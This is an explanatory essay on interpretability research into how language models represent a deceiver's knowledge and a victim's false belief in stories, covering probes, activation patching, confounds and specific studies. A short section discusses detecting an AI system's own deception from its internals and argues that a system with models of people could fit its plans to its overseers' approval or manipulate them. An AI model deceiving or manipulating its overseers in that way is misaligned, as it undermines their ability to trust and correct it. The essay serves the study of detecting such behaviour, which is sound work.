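# How language models track a deceiver's knowledge and a victim's false belief in stories

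## The states of mind in a story of deception, and how they are looked for in a model

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text piece by piece from a very large body of writing, much of it about people and a good deal of it about people misleading each other. To follow a story of deception, a reader has to keep apart what is true, what each character believes, and what one character thinks is in another's mind. Psychologists call the ability to track the mental states of others theory of mind. Researchers first tested language models for it by asking them questions about stories. More recently, some have begun to examine the numbers a model computes while it processes a story, to see whether they separately reflect a fact, one character's knowledge of it, and another character's false belief about it.

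Most of the stories in this research contain no deceit. A character leaves the room, misses an event and ends up with an outdated belief. In a story of deception, the deceiver wants the victim to form a false belief, and has a belief about whether the victim did.

### One story in seven versions

Tom keeps a ring in a drawer. While he is out, Mara moves it to a tin, and when he comes back she tells him it is in the vase. Tom believes her. Mara is the deceiver, the character who intends another to believe something false. Tom is the victim, the character she intends to mislead, whether or not he believes her. His belief about the vase is an induced false belief, which is a false belief that another character caused on purpose. Mara has a second-order belief, a belief about someone's belief, because she thinks Tom believes the ring is in the vase.

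Small changes to the plot change who believes what. In the plain truth version, Mara tells Tom that the ring is in the tin. In the honest mistake, she tells him it is in the vase because she wrongly remembers putting it there. In the unseen move, she puts the ring in the tin to keep it dry and says nothing, so Tom still thinks it is in the drawer. In the hiding version, she makes the same move so that he will not find the ring. In the doubted lie, Tom does not believe Mara and still thinks the ring is in the drawer, but she thinks he believed her. In the mistaken liar, a third character, Lena, has secretly put the ring in the vase, so Mara tells Tom the truth while trying to mislead him.

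| Version | Where the ring is | Where Mara believes it is | Where Tom believes it is | Where Mara thinks Tom believes it is | Does she mean to mislead him? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain truth | tin | tin | tin | tin | no |
| Lie | tin | tin | vase | vase | yes |
| Honest mistake | tin | vase | vase | vase | no |
| Unseen move | tin | tin | drawer | drawer | no |
| Hiding | tin | tin | drawer | drawer | yes |
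| Doubted lie | tin | tin | drawer | vase | yes |
| Mistaken liar | vase | tin | vase | vase | yes |

The lie on its own is a poor test of whether a model tracks Mara's mind. The ring is in the tin, and Mara believes it is there. Tom believes it is in the vase, and Mara thinks he believes that. A model could therefore answer all four questions about places by tracking only the facts and what Tom heard, without separately representing Mara's beliefs.

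The other versions remove these coincidences. The mistaken liar differs from the lie only in where the ring is, so activity that follows the facts should change between the two, while activity that follows Mara's belief should stay the same. The doubted lie changes only what Tom believes. The unseen move and hiding differ only in Mara's purpose. In the honest mistake, Mara says the same words as in the lie, but her belief is different, and so is her purpose. In hiding, Mara makes one of Tom's existing beliefs false instead of giving him a new one, so whether it counts as deception depends on the definition.

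Questions about second-order belief are especially easy for a model to answer correctly without working out that belief. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), a study of nested beliefs in language models, calls such a question shortcut-solvable if its correct answer is also the answer to a simpler question, such as where the object really is or what one of the characters believes. "Where does Mara think Tom believes the ring is?" is shortcut-solvable in six of the seven versions. The exception is the doubted lie, where the correct answer, the vase, differs from the ring's actual location and from where Mara and Tom each believe it is. Even in that version, a model could answer correctly by repeating the place Mara named aloud.

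### The false-belief task

The unseen move is an instance of the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out at what age children understand that others can be wrong. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe it in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a child watches a protagonist put an object in one place, then sees the object move to another place while the protagonist is away. The child then says where the protagonist will look. The correct answer is the old place, and a child who names the new one has reported where the object is instead of where the protagonist believes it is. Researchers now give language models similar items. In one from *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026), a man drops his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, a woman puts them in a desk drawer to tidy up, and the model has to choose where he will look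 first. A control item in the same collection also requires the model to keep an outdated record apart from the present facts, but it doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. In that item, a bus timetable printed last month is out of date because the transit agency changed a departure time, and the model has to say what time the old timetable gives.

Researchers have long argued over models' answers to such items. Keller and Eisenmann review a study by Michal Kosinski, who had a research assistant unaware of the hypothesis write forty new false-belief tasks, so that a model could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. Tomer Ullman then made small changes that remove the false belief. In a classic item, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and wrongly believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 often answered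 as if the person still could not see the popcorn. A later group traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of transparency, since the models did better when the story explained what a transparent bag lets a person see.

These models are old, and newer ones do well on simple items. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, report that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 made no errors on short stories in which two people paint an object and an observer sees only one of them do it. Better scores don't settle the dispute, because a model can reach a correct answer in more than one way, and that is a reason to look inside the model.

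### Why anyone wants to measure this

This research also has a practical motive. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) argue in the ethics section of *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that reading what a model writes may never be enough to spot deception or persuasion, which by their nature are hard to see from outside, so researchers need to learn their "neural signatures". Psychology gives this idea some support. Keller and Eisenmann cite Wimmer and Perner's observation that a person who deceives on purpose makes the other's wrong belief a sub-goal in a plan. A system that deceived a user in that way would need some internal representation of the user's false belief, which a detector might pick up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of work on the internals of neural networks, lists intents hidden from outputs, including deception,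 among the cases where internal methods are most needed.

Results from stories are not enough to build a detector for a model's own deception. A model that correctly processes Mara's lie represents her deceit without deceiving anyone, and it is unclear whether the same internal machinery would be at work if the model misled its own user. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) say the decisive experiment would be to alter a model's represented beliefs while it plays a game such as Hanabi, where success depends on theory of mind but nobody asks an explicit question about it. To their knowledge, no one has done this. A system could also mislead people through a habit it picked up in training, without representing their beliefs, and a detector built on belief tracking would miss it.

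Other researchers want a measurement because they would prefer some AI systems to have no models of people. Kumar and Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, argued for this in the 2019 post *Thoughts on Human Models*. They imagine a system that designs a transit network for a new city, and whose designers inspect the plan and like it. If the system knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, their approval is good evidence that the plan is sound. If it has also learned what people tend to approve of, the plan may look good because the system fitted it to their judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a good psychological model of humans makes manipulation easier, because it lets a system work out which mistakes people will make and what they will overlook.

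Kumar and Garrabrant do not present these arguments as decisive, and they list the difficulties. Many useful tasks are hard even to specify without reference to what people want, and puzzles written by people already contain some information about their writers. People who supervise a system's reasoning also give it a chance to learn about them. Language models are unlikely to lack models of people, since Kumar and Garrabrant expect training on human text and video to produce such models more readily than training in an artificial environment.

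Anyone who claimed to have built a system without models of people would still have to show that it has none, and questions about Tom and the ring can't show that. Barez and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent. A system that answers wrongly about the vase might have no representation of Tom's belief, or it might have one and have failed to use it.

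### Activations, the residual stream and attention heads

A model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Most short English words are single tokens, so we can treat tokens as words here. The model gives each word a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that adjust them to fit the earlier text. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

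Activations are the numbers a model computes at each layer for each word. The model's internal settings stay fixed after training, but it computes new activations for every text. For "Mara tells Tom that the ring is in the vase", every layer has one set of activations at "Tom", another at "ring" and another at "vase". The model converts the last layer's activations at the final word into a probability for each possible next token. If the story continues after this lie with "Tom thinks the ring is in the", a capable model should put most of the probability on "vase".

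The layers do not replace the vector at a word. Each one adds its result to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is the vector at some word after layer $\ell$, and $F_\ell$ is the computation that layer performs, then

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

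The layers do the computing, reading from the stream and adding to it. What one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. In large models, the stream at a single word can be tens of thousands of numbers long, so at "vase" it has room for the word's meaning as well as who spoke, to whom, and about which object.

How would anything about Mara get to the position of "vase" in the first place? Attention heads do this work. A head copies information from earlier words to the current one, and Elhage and colleagues stress that it involves two separate choices, where to copy from and what to copy. The output of a head at word $i$ is

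$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j,$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at word $j$, the weight $A_{ij}$ sets how much word $j$ contributes, and the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine which part of the stream the head picks up and in what form it adds that part at the new position. Suppose the text ends with "Tom thinks the ring is in the". A head at the last word could give nearly all its weight to "vase" and bring that place forward. If the text ends with "Mara thinks the ring is in the", the weight has to fall on "tin" instead, and something in the stream must make the difference.

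A subspace of the activations is a small set of directions that a researcher can read or replace without changing the rest. In a room, for example, the two directions of the floor form a subspace of the three dimensions, and a point can move across the floor without changing height. Elhage and colleagues note that each attention head uses a comparatively small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so two heads can write to the same stream without interfering with each other. If the model stores the place in one subspace at the word "vase" and the person who holds the belief about it in another, a researcher could change the place without changing the person.

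### Probes and interventions

The simplest way to look for a state of mind in the activations is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read off a label. To look for Tom's belief, one writes many stories on the pattern of the ring, runs the model on each, and saves the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and word. Each story gets a label, 1 if Tom believes the ring is in the vase and 0 if he doesn't. The probe then learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

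$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

is close to the label, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The model itself stays as it was. If the probe also predicts the labels of stories it has not met in training, the activations contain information from which a weighted sum can recover the label.

The choice of label determines what a probe is trained to detect. An oracle label records whether a statement is true in the story, as an all-knowing reader would judge. A protagonist label records whether a given character believes it. When Mara lies to Tom that "the ring is in the vase", the oracle label is false, Tom's label is true and Mara's is false. In the honest mistake, Mara believes the statement too, so her label becomes true and the other two stay the same. A researcher can train one probe on the oracle label and another on Tom's to test whether both can be read from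 the model's activations.

However, a probe can succeed on information that plays no part in the model's answer. Van Duijn and colleagues call this limitation the causal gap. To close it, researchers use interventions, in which they change the activations and see whether the answer changes too. The most common intervention is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, in one story Mara says that the ring is in the vase, and in another she says that it is still in the drawer. Both texts end with "Tom thinks the ring is in the". The researcher saves the vector at the last word of the drawer story, at some layer, puts it in the same position in the vase story, and lets the remaining layers finish. If the model now answers "drawer", the vector carried something that determines the answer. Repeating the swap at every layer and at other words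 shows where that information is at each stage.

Van Duijn and colleagues give a standard way to score a swap, as the share of the original difference that it restores:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{before}}}{P_{\text{donor}} - P_{\text{before}}}.$$

Each $P$ is the probability that the model answers "drawer". The three probabilities come from the vase story after the swap, the vase story before the swap, and the drawer story that supplied the vector. With made-up values of 0.65, 0.05 and 0.85, the effect is 0.75. Prakash and colleagues use a stricter measure. They first write down a step-by-step hypothesis of how the model finds a character's belief and work out what answer each swap should produce if the hypothesis is right. They then count how often the model gives that answer, over 80 cases per experiment. Agreement supports a specific account of the computation,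 as well as showing that the vector matters.

*Beyond Belief Nesting* also uses segment hiding, an intervention that doesn't need a second story. It blocks attention from the question and answer to one paragraph of the text and measures how far the probability of the original answer falls. A paragraph counts as critical if the answer's log probability drops by more than 1, which means the probability falls to less than about 37 per cent of its original value. In the ring story, this method could show whether an answer about Tom relies on the passage where Mara speaks or the one where she moves the ring.

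Copying a whole vector is a blunt instrument. The vector at the last word may hold the place, the person in question and much else, and the swap transfers all of it. Steele and colleagues therefore swap only a subspace. Their stories are even shorter than Tom's: Anna believes the cup is blue, and in a second text the colour is red. They copy one small slice of the activations from the red text into the blue one at the moment of answering, and the answer to what Anna thinks changes from blue to red. If $P$ is the operation that keeps only the part of a vector lying in the subspace, the altered vector is

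$$h' = h + P(h_{\text{donor}} - h),$$

so that the chosen slice comes from the donor text and everything else stays the same.

Both teams find the subspace automatically. Steele and colleagues use a search that adjusts the directions until the swap changes the answer as reliably as possible, while the model stays frozen. Prakash and colleagues start with a fixed set of directions and train a mask to select the ones they need. Steele and colleagues acknowledge that such a flexible search can find a subspace that works under the swap even though the model doesn't normally use it. They therefore test each subspace on items kept out of the search and compare it with a random subspace of the same kind. In their tests on Anna's beliefs, swapping the random subspace did not change the answer at all.

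## When a probe result shows a separate representation

Suppose a probe predicts Tom's belief from a model's activations and gets 95 per cent of new stories right. The probe could be using a representation of what Tom believes, or it could be using the facts of the story, Mara's words or the story's vocabulary, if any of these varies with his belief. The result could be taken to support four claims, each stronger than the last, and each claim needs its own evidence.

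| Claim | What it means for Tom's belief | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can recover Tom's label from the activations | Accuracy above a suitable baseline on stories kept out of the probe's training |
| Separately decodable | The probe still works when Tom's belief stops varying with the facts, Mara's words and other characters' beliefs | Stories that break each of those pairings |
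| Causal | Changing the activations changes the answer about Tom | An intervention with a predicted result, compared with a random change of the same kind |
| Isolated | The same change leaves answers about the ring and about Mara's beliefs as they were | The same intervention, followed by questions about the states it should not affect |

Evidence that a representation affects a model's answers does not show that the model represents belief separately from the facts. If researchers copy a whole vector into another story from one in which the ring is still in the drawer and Tom knows it, the model's answer about Tom could change to "drawer" because the vector carries over the ring's location rather than his belief about it.

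Machine learning researchers often use "representation" for any pattern of activations. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use it in the philosophers' narrower sense, for an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and so drive the system's behaviour. They distinguish the vehicle, such as a direction in the activations, from its content, which is what the vehicle stands for. When a probe result is misleading, the probe has often found a real vehicle, but the researcher has misidentified its content.

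### How a probe of the facts can pass for a probe of Tom's belief

Suppose every training story contains the lie, and the researcher pairs each one with two statements, "the ring is in the tin" and "the ring is in the vase". Tom believes the vase statement, which is false, and disbelieves the tin statement, which is true. If $o$ is the oracle label and $t$ is Tom's label, both written as 0 or 1, then $t = 1 - o$ in every case. A probe that detects only whether a statement is true can therefore predict Tom's belief with its sign flipped. Training finds that sign automatically, so the probe scores 100 per cent without any information about Tom.

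Now let half the stories be plain truths, in which Mara tells Tom that the ring is in the tin. Here $t = o$. The flipped probe is still right about every lie but wrong about every plain truth, so it scores

$$0.5 \times 100\% + 0.5 \times 0\% = 50\%.$$

Flipping the sign back only changes which half of the stories the probe gets wrong. If a share $q$ of the stories are lies, a probe of the facts can predict Tom's belief with an accuracy of at most the larger of $q$ and $1-q$. In a collection with 90 per cent lies, that limit is 90 per cent, so a probe for Tom's belief that scored 92 per cent would be barely better than a probe of the facts.

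This mixture still leaves another pairing intact, because Tom believes whatever Mara tells him in both versions. The doubted lie breaks it.

| Version | Statement | Is it true? | Did Mara say it? | Does Tom believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | vase | no | yes | yes |
| Lie | tin | yes | no | no |
| Plain truth | tin | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain truth | vase | no | no | no |
| Doubted lie | vase | no | yes | no |
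| Doubted lie | drawer | no | no | yes |

A probe that reads only Mara's words scores 100 per cent on lies and plain truths and zero on doubted lies. If half the collection is doubted lies, a quarter lies and a quarter plain truths, it scores 50 per cent overall, and so does a probe that reads only the facts. A linear probe that combined the two could reach 62.5 per cent, so a probe must score higher than that to show a separate representation. Mara's own belief matches the facts in all three versions, so testing whether the model tracks her knowledge requires other stories.

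Tests of models' answers have the same problem. Steele and colleagues asked a model with 3 billion parameters what one character thinks another believes. It scored 94 per cent when the text mentioned only one colour, which the model could copy, and 28 per cent when the text mentioned two. They also randomised the order of the clauses so that a model couldn't pass by repeating the last colour mentioned.

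### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A linear probe on a large model has thousands of weights, enough to fit almost any labelling of a few hundred stories, so good performance on the training stories is not evidence of a separate representation. One common check is to shuffle Tom's labels at random among the stories, train a second probe on them, and see whether it falls to the baseline on held-out stories. Zhu and colleagues trained probes for characters' beliefs without such controls. Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) later ran this check on probes of the same kind in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, and the probes trained on shuffled labels scored at chance.

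The baseline varies by task. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), which tested three symbolic tasks, probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50 per cent on parity, 24 per cent on nested brackets and 18 per cent on reorderings of three items. Probes trained on the real labels scored close to 100 per cent in every case but one, which reached 94 per cent.

A control task makes it easier to see how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. A probe that can memorise words will do well even on new sentences, because the arbitrary labels stay the same. In the ring stories, a control task might label every statement about the vase "believed" and every statement about the tin "not believed", whatever happens in the plot. Hewitt and Liang define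 a probe's selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

In part-of-speech labelling, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, meaning there was a larger gap between their scores on real and random labels. Low selectivity can be hard to interpret, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. This probe scored 74 per cent on random part-of-speech labels, only about 20 points below its score on the real ones, yet other tests in the paper suggested it was the most selective. The paper questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that activations can't contribute when the labels are random, so any success on those labels must come from the probe.

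Neither check catches the confound with the facts. In the collection made only of lies, the probe of the facts scores 100 per cent on Tom's real labels and about 50 on shuffled ones, so it looks highly selective. Catching the confound requires a control that keeps it in place. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control in a different setting. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by reading only a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage from position but removes any other link between states and labels. The probes still did better with the real labels in all 50 cases. On a scale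 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking, their average lead was 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another.

The same control works for Tom if the researcher shuffles his labels only among statements with the same oracle label. In the collection of lies, all the true statements have the same Tom label, and so do all the false ones, so shuffling changes nothing. The control probe also scores 100 per cent, and the apparent selectivity disappears. In the equal mixture of lies and plain truths, the control probe scores about 50 per cent. A probe that still scores well on the unshuffled labels must be using more than the facts, though it could be using Mara's words.

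### New templates and words that give the answer away

Suppose every story with a lie includes the words "Mara tricked Tom", no truthful story does, and the researcher tests the probe only on a statement about the vase. Tom believes that statement exactly when "tricked" appears, so a probe that detects the word scores 100 per cent. The same probe would wrongly classify Tom as fooled in a story where Mara tricked Lena while Tom watched.

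Asking about the tin as well helps, because the word "tricked" alone then predicts Tom's label only half the time. But a linear probe that combined the word with the facts could still get 75 per cent, and a nonlinear one could get every label right by reversing the facts whenever the word appeared. A better set of stories leaves the word out of many lies and includes it in stories where nobody misleads Tom. The researcher should also test on templates, the fixed patterns used to generate the stories, that were not used in training. Putting new names in an old template is a weak test, because the phrases that signal deception are still there.

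A probe that seems to generalise can fail when the wording changes slightly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on three late layers of LLaMA 30b to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were 81 to 83 per cent accurate on scientific facts, a subject that was not in their training data. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, worse than guessing. When they added the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training sets but not reliably elsewhere.

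For deception, the equivalent test would be to train a probe on stories with spoken lies about hidden objects and test it on stories with, say, forged letters or moved signposts. If the probe still worked, it would be less likely to be relying on a purely verbal shortcut. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model might track the victim's belief in both kinds of story but along different directions in its activations.

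### Changing one state and leaving the others alone

An intervention is more convincing when the hypothesis predicts a result that simpler explanations don't. Prakash and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using one story whose correct answer was coffee and another whose correct answer was tea. They copied a vector from the model's run on the second story into its run on the first. If the vector held the second story's answer, the model should switch to "tea". They hypothesized that in the middle layers the vector instead holds a reference to a position in the story, so the model should answer with the drink at that position in the first story, which was beer. The model did answer "beer", although that was not the correct answer to either question.

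For the isolated claim, the researcher applies the same change to a text with a different ending. If it makes the model answer "drawer" about Tom, it should leave "tin" in place when the text ends with "In fact the ring is in the" or "Mara thinks the ring is in the". Some other answers should change, such as where Tom will look first. Steele and colleagues measure leakage with a ratio that, for the question about the ring's real location, comes to

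$$\text{leakage} = \frac{E_{\text{Tom}} - E_{\text{random}}}{E_{\text{fact}} - E_{\text{random}}}.$$

Each $E$ is the effect that swapping one subspace has on that one answer. The three subspaces are the one found for Tom's belief, the one found for the facts, and a random one. If their effects were 0.13, 0.85 and 0.05, respectively, the leakage would be 0.1. Without the denominator, an answer that no swap can change would seem to show perfect isolation.

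### Whether the search creates what it finds

To change Tom's belief and nothing else, a researcher has to find its subspace, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, argue that a flexible enough search will find almost anything. In this kind of study, researchers fit a mapping between a network's activations and the variables of an algorithm, such as "what Tom believes". They then check that swaps in the network have the same effects as swaps in the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the mapping can be as complex as one likes, some mapping will align any algorithm with any network that meets five assumptions:

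- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network's parts can be matched to the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the activations preserve the whole text, so an unrestricted mapping can itself carry out the algorithm and then select a state that produces the right output.

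The theorem shows only that such mappings exist, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Nonlinear mappings reached perfect scores on randomly initialised models, which had learned nothing. They also aligned the algorithm, though less well, with the two smallest fully trained models, which can't do the task. But the mapping failed when the training and test sentences used different names.

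Linear mappings followed the models' performance much more closely and were nearly perfect only in the trained model. Sutter and colleagues say this hints in favour of linear methods, but that they can't justify it formally. Their linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear mapping may learn part of the task.

Steele and colleagues restrict the mapping to a linear subspace, compare each subspace with a random one, and rely on patterns that fitting alone would not produce. The random comparison is the weakest of these safeguards, because a random subspace hasn't been optimised for anything. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model would be a stricter test. The patterns are more persuasive, because optimising only answers about Anna's belief shouldn't favour any particular result on questions about reality, so a predicted result there is real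 evidence. Fitting also can't explain Prakash and colleagues' "beer" result, which appears when they copy the whole vector and fit no mapping. But copying whole vectors can't show that a representation is isolated, so the concern about fitting matters most for that claim, which is the strongest.

### When a tracked belief counts as belief-like

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether a language model's internal state is belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to varying degrees. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the criteria for a model's own beliefs, such as whether Paris is in France. A model can track Tom's belief about the vase without sharing it, so each criterion needs some adjustment.

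Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on subjects where the model should know the answer. For Tom, they must instead match what the story gives him reason to believe, so a good probe should label the vase statement as one he believes, even though it is false. Accuracy alone is not enough to show a separate representation, because many other properties correlate with the right label in any usable set of examples.

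A coherent probe should decode the same belief when a statement is rephrased and the opposite belief when it is negated. If Tom believes the ring is in the vase, the probe should also show that he disbelieves "the ring is not in the vase". This test applies to each character separately, because the lie leaves Tom and Mara with contradictory beliefs. If the story makes a character's own beliefs inconsistent, the decoded beliefs should be inconsistent too. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a probe can easily be coherent by accident, since "believed by most Westerners" is about as coherent as "true". A probe that tracks "what Mara said" instead of what Tom believes could pass for the same reason.

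Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across topics. This is partly a practical requirement, because a method that works only for cities is little help with anything else. A probe for Tom's beliefs should work for money and letters as well as rings. For deception, it should also work whether Tom's false belief came from hearing a lie or missing an event.

The use criterion requires the model to rely on the state as it would rely on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein find this hard to test for a model's own beliefs, because how a model uses a belief depends on what it is trying to do, and true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Use is easier to test for Tom's belief. If he wants the ring and believes it is in the vase, he should look there, so changing the model's representation of his belief should change where the model says he looks. Even a state that met all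 four criteria might not be isolated, since the same change could also alter the model's answer about the ring's real location. Steele and colleagues take no position on whether the states they study meet the criteria.

Herrmann and Levinstein also discuss the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's requirement that a representation be capable of misrepresenting. They consider it redundant for a model's own beliefs, but it is useful for Tom's. In the doubted lie, a model might wrongly answer that Tom thinks the ring is in the vase. If the probe's output is also "vase", the probe is probably reading the belief the model attributes to Tom. If the output is "drawer", the activations contain the right information, but the model did not use it in its answer.

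## The victim's false belief

Most studies that look for a character's false belief inside a language model have used stories in which the character misses an event. Nobody deceives this character, but like Tom she is wrong about the facts, so a model that tracks only the facts will get her belief wrong. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) began this line of work with two small models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-7B-Chat.

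### Noor and the oat milk

Their stories come from BigToM, a collection that Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues published in 2023. Each story follows a template in which the protagonist wants something and forms a true belief from something she does or sees. An event then changes the situation, and she either notices or doesn't.

In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer who asked for it. A coworker who didn't hear the request swaps the oat milk for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other. Zhu and colleagues paired each version with two statements, one saying that the pitcher contains almond milk and the other that it contains oat milk. Each of the four resulting texts has an oracle label and a protagonist label.

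| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | Oracle label | Protagonist label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | almond milk | true | true |
| Yes | oat milk | false | false |
| No | almond milk | true | false |
| No | oat milk | false | true |

The labels for the facts and for Noor's belief agree in only half the texts, so a probe for the facts scores 50 per cent on Noor's belief, as it did on the equal mixture of lies and plain truths.

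However, Noor's label follows from two simpler pieces of information, which milk the statement names and whether she saw the swap. Let $s$ be 1 for the almond statement and 0 for the oat statement, and let $v$ be 1 if she saw the swap and 0 if she didn't. A linear probe with access only to $s$ and $v$ computes a score $f(s,v) = as + bv + c$ and predicts that Noor believes the statement when the score is positive. To get all four texts right, $f(1,1)$ and $f(0,0)$ would have to be positive while $f(1,0)$ and $f(0,1)$ were negative. That is impossible, because

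$$f(1,1) + f(0,0) = a + b + 2c = f(1,0) + f(0,1).$$

Such a probe must misclassify at least one text in four, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75 per cent. If a linear probe scores higher on new stories, the model has probably partly combined the two pieces of information into something closer to "Noor believes this".

### One probe for each attention head

Zhu and colleagues ran the model on each text and saved the output of every attention head at the last word. They then trained two linear probes for each head, one on the oracle label and one on the protagonist label.

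Many of Mistral's attention heads encoded the oracle label, and the best predicted it with 97.8 per cent accuracy, averaged over 100 random splits of the data. Most heads predicted the protagonist label no better than chance, but a small group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy in the main results.

That figure is slightly too high, because with so many heads the best score on any one split is partly luck. Over the 100 splits, the best head for the protagonist label averaged 78.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 77.4 to 79.2. It was right about 76.2 per cent of the texts in which the protagonist missed the event, so its success did not come only from stories in which she knew the facts. Zhu and colleagues tested the ten best heads against a baseline of 75 per cent, which is also the most that a linear probe could get from the two separate pieces of information.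 All ten beat it after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. This is some evidence that these heads carry a combined signal, though the margin is only about three points.

They also trained a joint probe, which chooses among the four combinations of labels. It has a set of weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each combination $k$, and it turns the four scores for a head's output $x$ into probabilities:

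$$p_k = \frac{e^{w_k \cdot x + b_k}}{\sum_{m=1}^{4} e^{w_m \cdot x + b_m}}.$$

The best head scored 79.0 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a single head can encode both perspectives at once, including whether they agree.

The joint result is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination of labels is one row of the table above, and each row has a different combination of milk and whether Noor saw the swap. A linear probe with four outputs can identify all four rows from those two facts alone, so it could score 100 per cent on a head that held both without combining them. The two-way probe is therefore the better test of whether the model represents Noor's belief. Small neural networks also did better than linear probes in this study, but a nonlinear probe can combine the two facts even if the head does not.

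### Changing the answer about Noor

When Zhu and colleagues asked Mistral what the protagonist believed and gave it two options, it usually described the facts. It was right 95 per cent of the time when she had noticed the event and only 33 per cent when she had missed it. They tried to correct this by changing the outputs of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes while the model wrote its answer. For each head, the change was

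$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma_\theta\,\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a direction taken from a probe's weights, $\sigma_\theta$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. They compared several directions.

| Direction of the push in Mistral | Accuracy when the protagonist notices the event | Accuracy when she misses it | Scenarios with both versions right |
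|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| "True for the protagonist" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| "True for the protagonist, false for the oracle" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The last direction, from the joint probe, doubled accuracy on false beliefs. Accuracy on true beliefs fell by ten points, partly because the model gave more answers in an invalid format. The plain protagonist direction did not help.

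Zhu and colleagues suggest that the oracle signal may be strong enough to overpower the protagonist direction. A simpler explanation is also possible. The protagonist direction stands for "she believes this statement", which favours neither statement when the model is choosing between two. The joint direction stands for "she believes this statement and it is false", which favours the statement about oat milk. Oat milk is the right answer if Noor missed the swap and the wrong one if she saw it, which would explain why one column of the table rises while the other falls.

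The push also made Mistral's answers depend more on whether Noor saw the swap, so a bias towards the outdated answer cannot fully explain its results. A model that ignored what she saw would give the same answer to both versions, and its two accuracies would add up to 1. Mistral's added up to 1.28 before the push and 1.51 after it. The evidence for DeepSeek is weaker. The same kind of push raised its accuracy on false beliefs from 0.47 to 0.74 but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 0.73 to 0.63. The share of scenarios in which it got both versions right barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.38, and was slightly higher with a random push, at 0.40.

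These experiments support the causal claim, since changing the activations changed the answers and, in Mistral, a random change of the same kind did not. They do not support the claim that Noor's belief is isolated from the facts. The direction that worked is defined partly by the facts, and Zhu and colleagues did not report whether the push also changed the model's answer about what was really in the pitcher. If the model began to answer "oat milk" to that question too, its better answers about Noor might only reflect a change in its account of the world. Zhu and colleagues did find that the push left Mistral's performance on general tests almost unchanged. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, went from 57.5 to 57.7 per cent. This rules out general damage to the model, but not a change in its answers about the facts of the story.

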